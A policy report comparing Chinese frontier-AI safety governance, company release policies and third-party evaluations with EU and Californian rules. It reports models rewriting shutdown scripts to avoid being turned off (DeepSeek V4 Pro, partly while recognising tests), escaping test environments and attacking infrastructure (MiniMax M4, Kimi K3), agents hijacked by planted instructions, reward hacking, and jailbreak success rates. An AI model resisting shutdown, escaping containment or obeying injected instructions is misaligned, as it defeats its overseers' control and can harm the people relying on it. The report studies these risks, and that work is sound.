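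Thirteen companies signed separate AIIA commitments on agent safety in early February 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. On 5 February, MIIT warned through its vulnerability database about security risks in OpenClaw, an agent that was spreading quickly in China. The AIIA then focused on the cloud companies that host such agents, collecting good practices and running security tests.

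Nobody has reported the AIIA auditing a signatory or expelling one for breaking its promises. The alliance depends on its members' cooperation, so it has little reason to embarrass them. CAICT has the skills to check, but it has usually published its test results without company names, so customers can't tell from them which signatories did badly.

The promises might matter more in court. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that under the official commentary on the Supreme People's Court's Opinion, developers and providers are expected to take more care as their systems become more autonomous. Someone harmed by an agent could cite the February commitments as evidence of what the company considered careful.

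### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risk", the first document in which it said when it would withhold a model's weights. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), DeepSeek's definition of loss of control includes models that copy themselves, deceive people or seek power.

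Before releasing a model, DeepSeek's staff are to ask what it can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. The second question matters because a model that can deceive people may not be inclined to.

Publishing weights needs a separate approval from offering the model online, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com. DeepSeek's staff must also test any model they plan to publish with the online service's filters switched off. They then place it in one of three tiers, which 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, sets out in detail:

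| Tier | The model's ability in one risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | A "red line" analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval, and a red line analysis that shows a documented safety margin |

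Staff rate each risk area separately. A model that was mediocre at chemistry but the best in the world at hacking would be rated L1 for chemistry and L3 for hacking, and the L3 rating could lead the company to keep the model's weights private. The red lines come from a risk framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

One weakness of the tiers is that the thresholds move whenever a competitor releases something stronger. If the best open-weight model scored 50 on a hacking test, a new DeepSeek model that scored 65 would need a red line analysis. If another company then published a model that scored 70, the same DeepSeek model would drop to L1 without having become any safer. This is partly reasonable, because the DeepSeek model adds little danger once criminals can download a stronger one. But if several companies follow the same reasoning, a single careless release can loosen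 the rules for all of them. DeepSeek says its risk estimates will record a model's cumulative contribution to a danger as well as its marginal contribution, which could help if the committee takes the cumulative figure seriously.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. Some of the people who decide whether a model is safe to publish may therefore be responsible for its commercial success. DeepSeek records the safety margin only internally, but it promises to publish a short model card with every release. The card is to summarise the test results, including any from outside evaluators, and give the reasons for the decision to release the model.

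DeepSeek removed its AI risk management policy from its website within a day of publishing it, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may simply be correcting the policy, but a company that can withdraw a policy that quickly can also change it just before an important launch. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies in such a competitive industry will strictly follow their own rules once safety conflicts with profit.

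DeepSeek had already done something more convincing by commissioning Concordia AI to evaluate a version of its V4-Pro model. Concordia AI published the results on 25 November, including the finding that the model sometimes tried to rewrite its own shutdown script. The arrangement has flaws, since DeepSeek chose the evaluator and took its red lines from a framework that the evaluator helped write. But few companies pay for evaluations and disclose unfavorable results that they could have withheld.

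AI Safety in China noted in October 2026 that DeepSeek has also worked on reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in training without properly doing its task. This work serves both safety and profit, because customers won't pay for an agent that only appears to fix their software.

### ByteDance, Moonshot and MiniMax

ByteDance has reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety, at the same level as Douyin and Seed, its model-building unit. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) names its head as Wang Yinglei, who previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The department grew out of a data team, and TechNode lists its work as finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data. Clean data can make a model safer, but ByteDance would need this work to build a good product anyway. Nothing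 in the report suggests that the department can block a release or tests models for dangerous abilities.

When Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, it said it had deliberately made the model worse at cyberattacks. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), on ChinaTechNews.com, the company removed cyber-related data from the training material and practice environments while keeping general coding skills. It planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

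Leaving hacking skills out of an open-weight model's training is a better safeguard than training it to refuse. People who download a model that knows how to hack can remove its refusals fairly easily. If it never learned the skill, they have to teach it, which takes data, expertise and computing power. But general coding ability helps with hacking, so some of the skill will remain. Moonshot also promised only to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with its open weights. Like DeepSeek's tiers, that promise would let the company release a model with more hacking ability once a competitor had done so.

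观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also announced they will reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models. MiniMax instead kept these abilities but restricted access to them. In the Global Times article *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, Ma (2026) reports that MiniMax's new M4 model broke published encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken, escaped from a test environment and attacked MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax strengthened its defences, left some of the abilities out of the public version and will offer them to a few Chinese research institutions.

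MiniMax discovered this during training and testing, which the Interim Measures don't cover, so outsiders learned about the attacks only because the company chose to disclose them.

### The GLM-5.3 release

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai wanted to use the time to test and strengthen its safety controls. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments.

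Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise on cyber tasks. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws in software, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It came third behind those two among the models Z.ai tested on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn real flaws into working attacks.

Z.ai presented the model as useful for defending against cyberattacks. It said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Its argument has some independent support, since Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after American models refused to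 help.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that after the review, Z.ai released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them. The article contrasts this temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of cyberattacks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had publicly warned about open-weight models with such capabilities on 17 August, three days after the announcement. His warning had merit, but OpenAI was also competing with Z.ai's free model.

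The two-week delay probably did some good, because it gave defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers got the same tool, and the partners might have caught a serious problem. But many organisations take months to install a repair. Z.ai had also announced the length of the delay before the review was finished, so the delay looked more like a postponement than a decision about whether to release the model at all. The company published its hacking scores, but the accounts of the launch don't mention any result that would have led it to keep the weights private.

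Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model once the weights were public.

### Why developers give their best models away

Moonshot illustrates the commercial case for open weights. In July 2026, it had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Scientific American reported that it still planned to publish the full weights within a week, which would let other companies run the model on their own machines. A developer short of chips can reach far more users this way than it could serve itself. Some of those users will later pay for its hosted service, and programmers who have built a product around its model have a reason to stay with its next version.

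Openness is also a selling point. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* ranks it alongside performance among the top factors people consider when choosing a model. With an open model, a business can keep its data on its own computers and doesn't have to worry that the developer will raise prices or cut off access. That reassurance may do more to help a little-known Chinese start-up win cautious foreign customers than a slightly better model would.

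The government also benefits from open models. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says they help China's domestic chip industry and spread its technical standards to developing countries. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Jamestown says Beijing may introduce graded rules, with tighter control of riskier models.

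Releasing a model early increases all these benefits, but a developer that later finds a danger can fix only its own hosted service. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore argues that developers should open a model only when they have credible evidence that they can limit its risks, and not because of commercial pressure. A developer that follows this advice may lose users to competitors that don't.

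### The October export controls

On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data and agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would also ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of tools that find vulnerabilities. Companies can export restricted technologies if they follow the rules.

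The draft is open for comment, but the system has required companies to register some transfers in advance since the day of the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

The draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology but excludes access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). This distinction is important for open-weight developers. Z.ai might need permission before foreigners could run a model like GLM-5.3, which was trained to find vulnerabilities, on their own servers, but it could keep selling them access through its API.

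AI Safety in China told its readers not to expect the end of open weights, but the controls could give officials their first binding authority over the release of weights based on a model's capabilities. They would be an odd safety rule, because a criminal in China or a foreign customer with an API account could still use the model unless the developer's own filters stopped them. They also wouldn't affect weights that are already public. The draft cites the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure, but Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times also defend it as a way to stop core technology from leaving the country.

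The controls might still change what companies choose to build. If a strong hacking ability means paperwork and delay, removing it becomes easier than keeping it. Moonshot announced its limits eight days after the draft appeared. Training a model takes much longer than that, so Moonshot had probably decided on the limits before the draft came out, although officials may have told companies in advance what to expect.

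### Building first and adding safeguards later

Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote in the CAC's official magazine in mid-2026 that Chinese companies build models first and add guardrails later, and that China must stop treating AI safety as an afterthought (Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026)). Since March, Zhou has also chaired the new TC260 working group that writes AI safety standards, so he can try to turn his criticism into requirements. His laboratory does safety research and would gain from more demand for it.

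GLM-5.3 fits his description closely. Z.ai taught a model to hack, found that it was very good at hacking, and then set aside two weeks for safety. MiniMax also restricted M4 only after seeing what it could do. Moonshot is the clearest exception, since it changed the training itself. DeepSeek promises a similar approach, screening its data before training and assessing risks both during training and before release, but it put this in writing almost two years after R1 made the company famous.

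The companies reply that open models help defenders, for example by letting more organisations fix old software. This is a good argument for publishing most models, and Hugging Face's experience supports it. It is less persuasive for biological weapons, where defenders can't distribute a fix quickly, and it isn't a reason to delay testing until the model is finished.

Global Times presents the recent restrictions as evidence that Chinese companies take responsibility for safety. Some of this may be marketing, since calling a model too dangerous to release also tells customers that it is powerful. Z.ai announced its delay together with scores that beat American rivals. But Moonshot gave up an ability that some customers would have paid for, which marketing doesn't explain well. The change since August looks real, at least for cyberattacks. There is much less evidence that companies have given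 anything up to reduce the other dangers on DeepSeek's list.

Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, want a permanent centre where experts, companies and regulators would assess the risks of open-source models. According to Concordia AI's summary of their paper, they argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess such models or track how they spread. Until such a centre exists, outsiders have to rely on what the companies release. They can download the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and measure whether it really is worse at hacking, but they can't find out whether DeepSeek's ethics committee has ever turned down a model.

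## What tests of Chinese models show

The leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can test the models without permission. Chinese state institutes, Concordia AI, and the American and British governments have done so. They found that models from companies operating within China's filing system often helped with cyberattacks or answered sensitive biology questions. American models usually refused more requests in the same tests, but the Chinese developers also differed a lot from one another.

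These results are compatible with the CAC's checks. A chatbot can give acceptable answers to 90% of the filing questions, most of which concern unlawful or offensive content, and still write malware. An evaluator may also test a different version from the one the company filed.

### CAICT's tests of coding models

In July 2025, CAICT released an evaluation of 15 open-source models that write code. Nine came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT tested how often the models made mistakes, such as writing faulty code, and how easily people could misuse them to write malware. It rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

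The full results came out that November, and AI Safety in China summarised them. Testers without expert skills got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could cause real harm without changes. When the testers used more advanced tricks to get around the safeguards, the models rejected fewer than 40% of requests. The models refused to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes 53.7% of the time.

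A 32.7% success rate understates the risk because an attacker can try again. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries three times has about a 70% chance (1 − 0.673³) of getting working attack code at least once. Code that works in a test may still fail against a well-defended company. CAICT tested only Chinese models, so its results can't be used to compare them with American ones.

CAICT was less worried about loss of control. The report that accompanied the results ranks risks by severity, likelihood and how mature the technology is. It rates loss of control "medium-low priority" because CAICT thinks it unlikely in the near term. The report doesn't discuss biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, although CAICT's president had publicly called those risks important.

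In a separate CAICT evaluation of hallucination, the tendency to make things up, all 15 models had a rate above 10%, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. CAICT's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, had included questions that tested models for power-seeking and hostility to humanity, but its update for early 2025 covered only hallucination. Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, took this as a sign that CAICT was narrowing its work. He later withdrew that conclusion because he had missed the coding tests.

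### Anonymous results and friendly testers

CAICT named the three companies in the coding evaluation, but it publishes most of its findings without naming the model. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) quotes a finding about "a domestic reasoning large model released in 2025" whose rate of harmful output rose by 200% under attack. That tripling would worry any bank or hospital that used the model, but its managers can't tell whether theirs is the one CAICT tested. The finding therefore doesn't lead customers to leave the developer for a competitor that spent more on safety.

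Companies may cooperate more if bad results stay private, and a public list of the models that most readily write malware would help criminals. CAICT could deal with both problems by giving developers a few months to fix their models before naming them. It does sometimes name models. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, it reported that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories. Researchers at Peking University also named R1 when they found that a short, harmless question could make it reason endlessly. DeepSeek has a commercial reason to fix that fault, since it wastes computing power.

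For its 2026 programme, CAICT invited companies to register their models, planned the tests for June and July, and said it would then issue certificates and publicise the results. The tests include coding models, AI smartphones, platforms for building models, and automated security testing by agents. Certificates can put some pressure on developers if customers start asking for them. But a company that expects to do badly can decide not to register, and customers won't know why.

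CAICT also has a conflict of interest, because its parent ministry promotes the industry and CAICT relies on the AIIA to bring companies into its tests each year. Four people from CAICT, the AIIA, MIIT and the police ministry wrote one of its 2025 reports on AI safety. CAICT still rated 11 of the 15 coding models as medium or high risk, so the conflict hasn't stopped it from reporting bad results. The conflict more likely affects which results CAICT publishes with names.

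MIIT is planning another benchmark through a different body, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre. In July the centre asked companies and experts to help build it, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in GB/T 45654-2025, the standard used in filing. It will use automated attacks and human testers to score models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness.

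The attacks could make the benchmark harder to pass than the filing test, in which a company writes its own questions. But none of the six headings covers dangerous abilities or loss of control, unless the centre includes them under "value alignment". Companies that help build the benchmark will know what it measures and may argue against tests their models would fail. The centre could reduce this problem by keeping the final questions secret from them.

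### The Frontier AI Risk Monitor

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor covers the dangers that the official tests mostly leave out. It launched in late 2025 and tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

In each area, a model gets a capability score for what it can do and a safety score for how well it refuses harmful requests or otherwise behaves. The risk index combines the two, so it rises when a model becomes more capable and falls when it becomes safer. A simplified version would be

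R = C × (1 − S/100),

where C is capability and S is safety, both out of 100. Concordia AI's own formula may weight the scores differently. Suppose that a model scores 50 for capability and 80 for safety. Its risk is 50 × 0.2 = 10. If the next version scores 75 for capability and its safety stays the same, its risk rises to 15. The developer would have to raise the safety score to about 87 just to bring the risk back to 10. A company can therefore work as hard on safety as it did last year and still release a riskier model.

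According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, in the year before the first report the highest risk index rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Models that reason step by step before answering were far more capable than the others but no safer.

Risk varied among both Chinese and American models. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk in all four areas. The cyberattack, biology and chemistry risks of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell. Tencent's Hunyuan became much riskier in biology, while xAI's Grok, an American model, had a sharp rise in loss-of-control risk. On a test of 31 jailbreaks (ways of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards), only GPT and Claude consistently scored above 80 out of 100. On one test of dangerous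 biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of harmful requests, and 35% refused fewer than 20%.

AI Safety in China reported that by May 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had made no progress. This finding covers the monitored developers in general, so the problem isn't limited to Chinese companies. It is also easier to train a model to refuse a request for a weapon than to make sure that an agent will accept being shut down, because a refusal is a single answer and an agent can go wrong at any point in a long task.

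Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform in Shanghai on 19 July 2026. According to the update, risk indices had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold. In the simplified formula above, a model whose capability score rose from 50 to the maximum of 100 would only double its risk if safety stayed the same. A larger jump would need much worse safety, a low starting point, or a formula that counts some abilities heavily once a model passes a certain level. The reference to a threshold makes the last explanation plausible. Part of the rise may also come from changes between versions of the platform, so it does not show that developers had become several times more careless since May.

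### What happened when DeepSeek paid for a test

The most detailed independent test of a recent Chinese model is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek commissioned it, but Concordia AI designed the tests, and DeepSeek couldn't change or block the findings. The two agreed in advance on a fee that didn't depend on the results. Concordia AI compared the August version of V4 Pro with the April version, two rival Chinese models (GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

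The August version had weaker dangerous abilities than the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas tested. It could help someone find and exploit a security flaw, but couldn't carry out a whole attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help people with laboratory problems that would otherwise require an expert. It avoided persuading people on harmful topics more often than before, but still clearly less often than the other models.

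Concordia AI ran the tests with and without guardrails, which are protections added around the model. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's answers lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails restored between 18.2 and 47.3 points, depending on the risk. With guardrails, the model was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models in the test.

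The 40% figure is good evidence that the model can resist shutdown and sometimes does, but it is a poor estimate of how often a customer's agent would resist. Concordia AI found that the model often recognised when it was being tested, particularly in the shutdown tests. It might have behaved better because it suspected that someone was watching, or it might have treated the shutdown as part of a game and resisted more than it would in real use.

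### American and British tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its first major evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, answered 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

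Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better less than a year later. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked against it. When CAISI then used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even with a jailbreak.

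But GLM-5.2 never refused in ten longer tasks where CAISI asked it to turn known software flaws into working attacks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese ones. CAISI didn't check whether the biology answers were correct, so a detailed but useless answer counted against the model as much as a dangerous one.

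CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. The first, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The second is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting either kind of task.

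| Test | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests answered after a jailbreak, 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528: 94% | 8% |
| ExploitBench score, GLM-5.2 assessment, 2026 | GLM-5.2: 21% | Opus 4.8: 38%; GPT-5.5: 41%; Mythos Preview: 57% |
| ExploitBench tasks with full control of the target program, 2026 | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | Strongest models: 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the 32-step network attack, 2026 | GLM-5.2: step 11; Kimi K3: step 17 | Strongest models: step 28.5 |

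Only the first row measures safeguards. The others measure how dangerous a model could be, so the Chinese models' lower scores are reassuring in the short term but aren't a safety achievement. For these tests, the evaluators switched off the American models' outer safeguards to see what the models could do. Small differences in scores mean little, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint one.

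K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven. With so few attempts, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated company also had no defenders watching its network, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. K3 could probably attack a small, badly protected business by itself if someone gave it initial access, but the result doesn't show that it could break into a bank.

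Researchers at the American firm Frontier Security later reported that K3 escaped from a test environment built by UK AISI, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say*.

Chinese models are also catching up on dangerous abilities. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 and estimated the overall American lead at about eight months. If these gaps last, an ability that an American company restricts with filters and registration could appear in a downloadable model within a year, leaving defenders less than a year to prepare.

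### The interests of the American evaluators

CAISI works for a government that wants American AI to win. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST, its parent agency. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models. When CAISI published the DeepSeek results, Lutnick used them to argue for buying American products, saying they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

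This interest could affect which models CAISI tests, which results it headlines and which comparisons it chooses. Its methods raise some of the same doubts. In the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, it used the American models as companies sell them, with extra filters, but ran the Chinese models from their weights without extra filters. The tests fairly represent what people get when they download a model, but they represent Z.ai's own service less accurately, and CAISI acknowledges that testing that service might give different results.

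The main findings are still credible. Concordia AI, which has no reason to promote American companies, also found that GPT and Claude resisted jailbreaks most consistently. CAISI reported several results favorable to Z.ai, including its success against hijacking, and CAISI's British partner endorsed the Kimi results. The broad claim that American AI is safe would be harder to defend. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* runs the same private tests on many models. In those tests, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of breaking the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of breaking those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

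### Why a model does badly

A model can do poorly on a safety test for at least three reasons: its developer put less effort into safety, published the weights, or focused on preventing harms the test doesn't measure. These problems need different responses, since a regulator can require more testing but can't add a filter to a model that people have already downloaded.

Open weights explain part of the gap. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, only the American models had outer filters, and Concordia AI's results for DeepSeek show how much difference such protection makes. A good refusal score for an open model applies only to unaltered copies.

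But some open-weight models do well without filters. CAISI included OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss in the 2025 comparison. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the American models answered 5% to 12% of jailbroken requests. If that range includes gpt-oss, publishing the weights can't explain why DeepSeek's model answered 94% of them.

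A comparison by Ubicloud, a cloud company, supports the same conclusion. On well-known safety benchmarks, the American open-weight model Nemotron 3 Ultra averaged 93.6 out of 100 and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 78.9. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which is both Chinese and open-weight, scored about the same as Claude. Ubicloud has a commercial interest in which models its customers choose, and it warns that models with similar averages can differ in important ways. Even so, Kimi's score makes it hard to argue that Chinese or open-weight models must be unsafe.

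Different priorities explain some other results. CAICT says that Chinese tests mainly check whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks and malicious intent. The clearest example is CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models, which CAISI counted as a failing. A DeepSeek model that contradicted the party on the same subjects could get the company into trouble with the CAC, so DeepSeek may have worked hard to produce those answers.

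Cyberattacks are a less certain case. GLM-5.2 refused openly malicious requests but helped to develop attacks when nobody mentioned a criminal purpose. Security teams also develop attacks to find out which flaws to fix first, and Z.ai promotes its models for defence, so it may have chosen not to block these tasks. That choice would also suit the company commercially, since a model that refuses security work is less useful to security teams. The biology results are harder to explain by commercial or political priorities, because few paying customers need detailed answers to sensitive biology questions, and Chinese leaders don't want biological weapons any more than American leaders do.

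Lower effort is the hardest cause to prove from outside. The best evidence comes from comparing developers who face the same rules and publish their weights. Kimi K2.6 scored far above DeepSeek V4 Pro in Ubicloud's comparison, and GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models in CAISI's. DeepSeek also made V4 Pro substantially safer between April and August 2026 while keeping its weights open. The company could probably have made the earlier version safer by spending more time on it, although it may also have learned new methods in those four months.

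Leading Chinese AI companies rarely publish safety results for specific models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine of these companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31, or 3.6%, had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested many of the others privately, and some of the 857 were probably minor versions of the same model. But publishing an existing result takes little effort, and a company with good results from good tests has a strong commercial reason to show them to customers. For many of the models without published results, the tests therefore probably went badly or never took place.

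## How China's system compares with the European Union and the United States

Chinese law doesn't require developers to publish their safety results, and most keep them private. The European Union and three American states require developers of the most powerful models to assess catastrophic risks and disclose at least part of what they find. But developers don't need approval from EU or state officials before releasing a model, and the EU has not yet fined anyone under its rules for these models.

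### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under Article 53, a provider must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

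The Act presumes such a risk if the developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps, to train the model. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is similarly capable. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among these risks. China's binding rules contain no comparable duty.

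Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories to its safety chapter write a framework for judging when a risk is acceptable and give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. They also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe enough or they can't find anyone qualified. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, but no Chinese developer. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta didn't sign the code. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way.

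These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, examine a model and order corrections. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, and the Commission has asked for 38 more staff. The office is small for the amount of work it has, but no Chinese agency is responsible for this kind of work.

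The EU has postponed other parts of the Act. A 2026 package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, moved the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to 2 December 2027. Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028. The same package's ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent took effect sooner, on 2 December 2026 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

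The EU's labelling duties began on 2 August 2026, eleven months after China's. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks.

### California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no federal law that requires developers to test frontier models. California passed the first state law specifically on frontier model safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million.

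California's AI safety law requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, update it every year and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. The developer must also publish, by the time it releases a new model, a report that includes its assessment of these risks (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law*).

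SB 53 also covers some risks before a model's release. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. China's generative AI measures exempt such internal use. SB 53 exempts these summaries, incident reports and covered employees' reports from the state's public records law, so the public doesn't see everything that officials see.

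Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A large developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A California Legislature analysis lists amendments that reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, and excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Chinese officials softened their drafts in similar ways.

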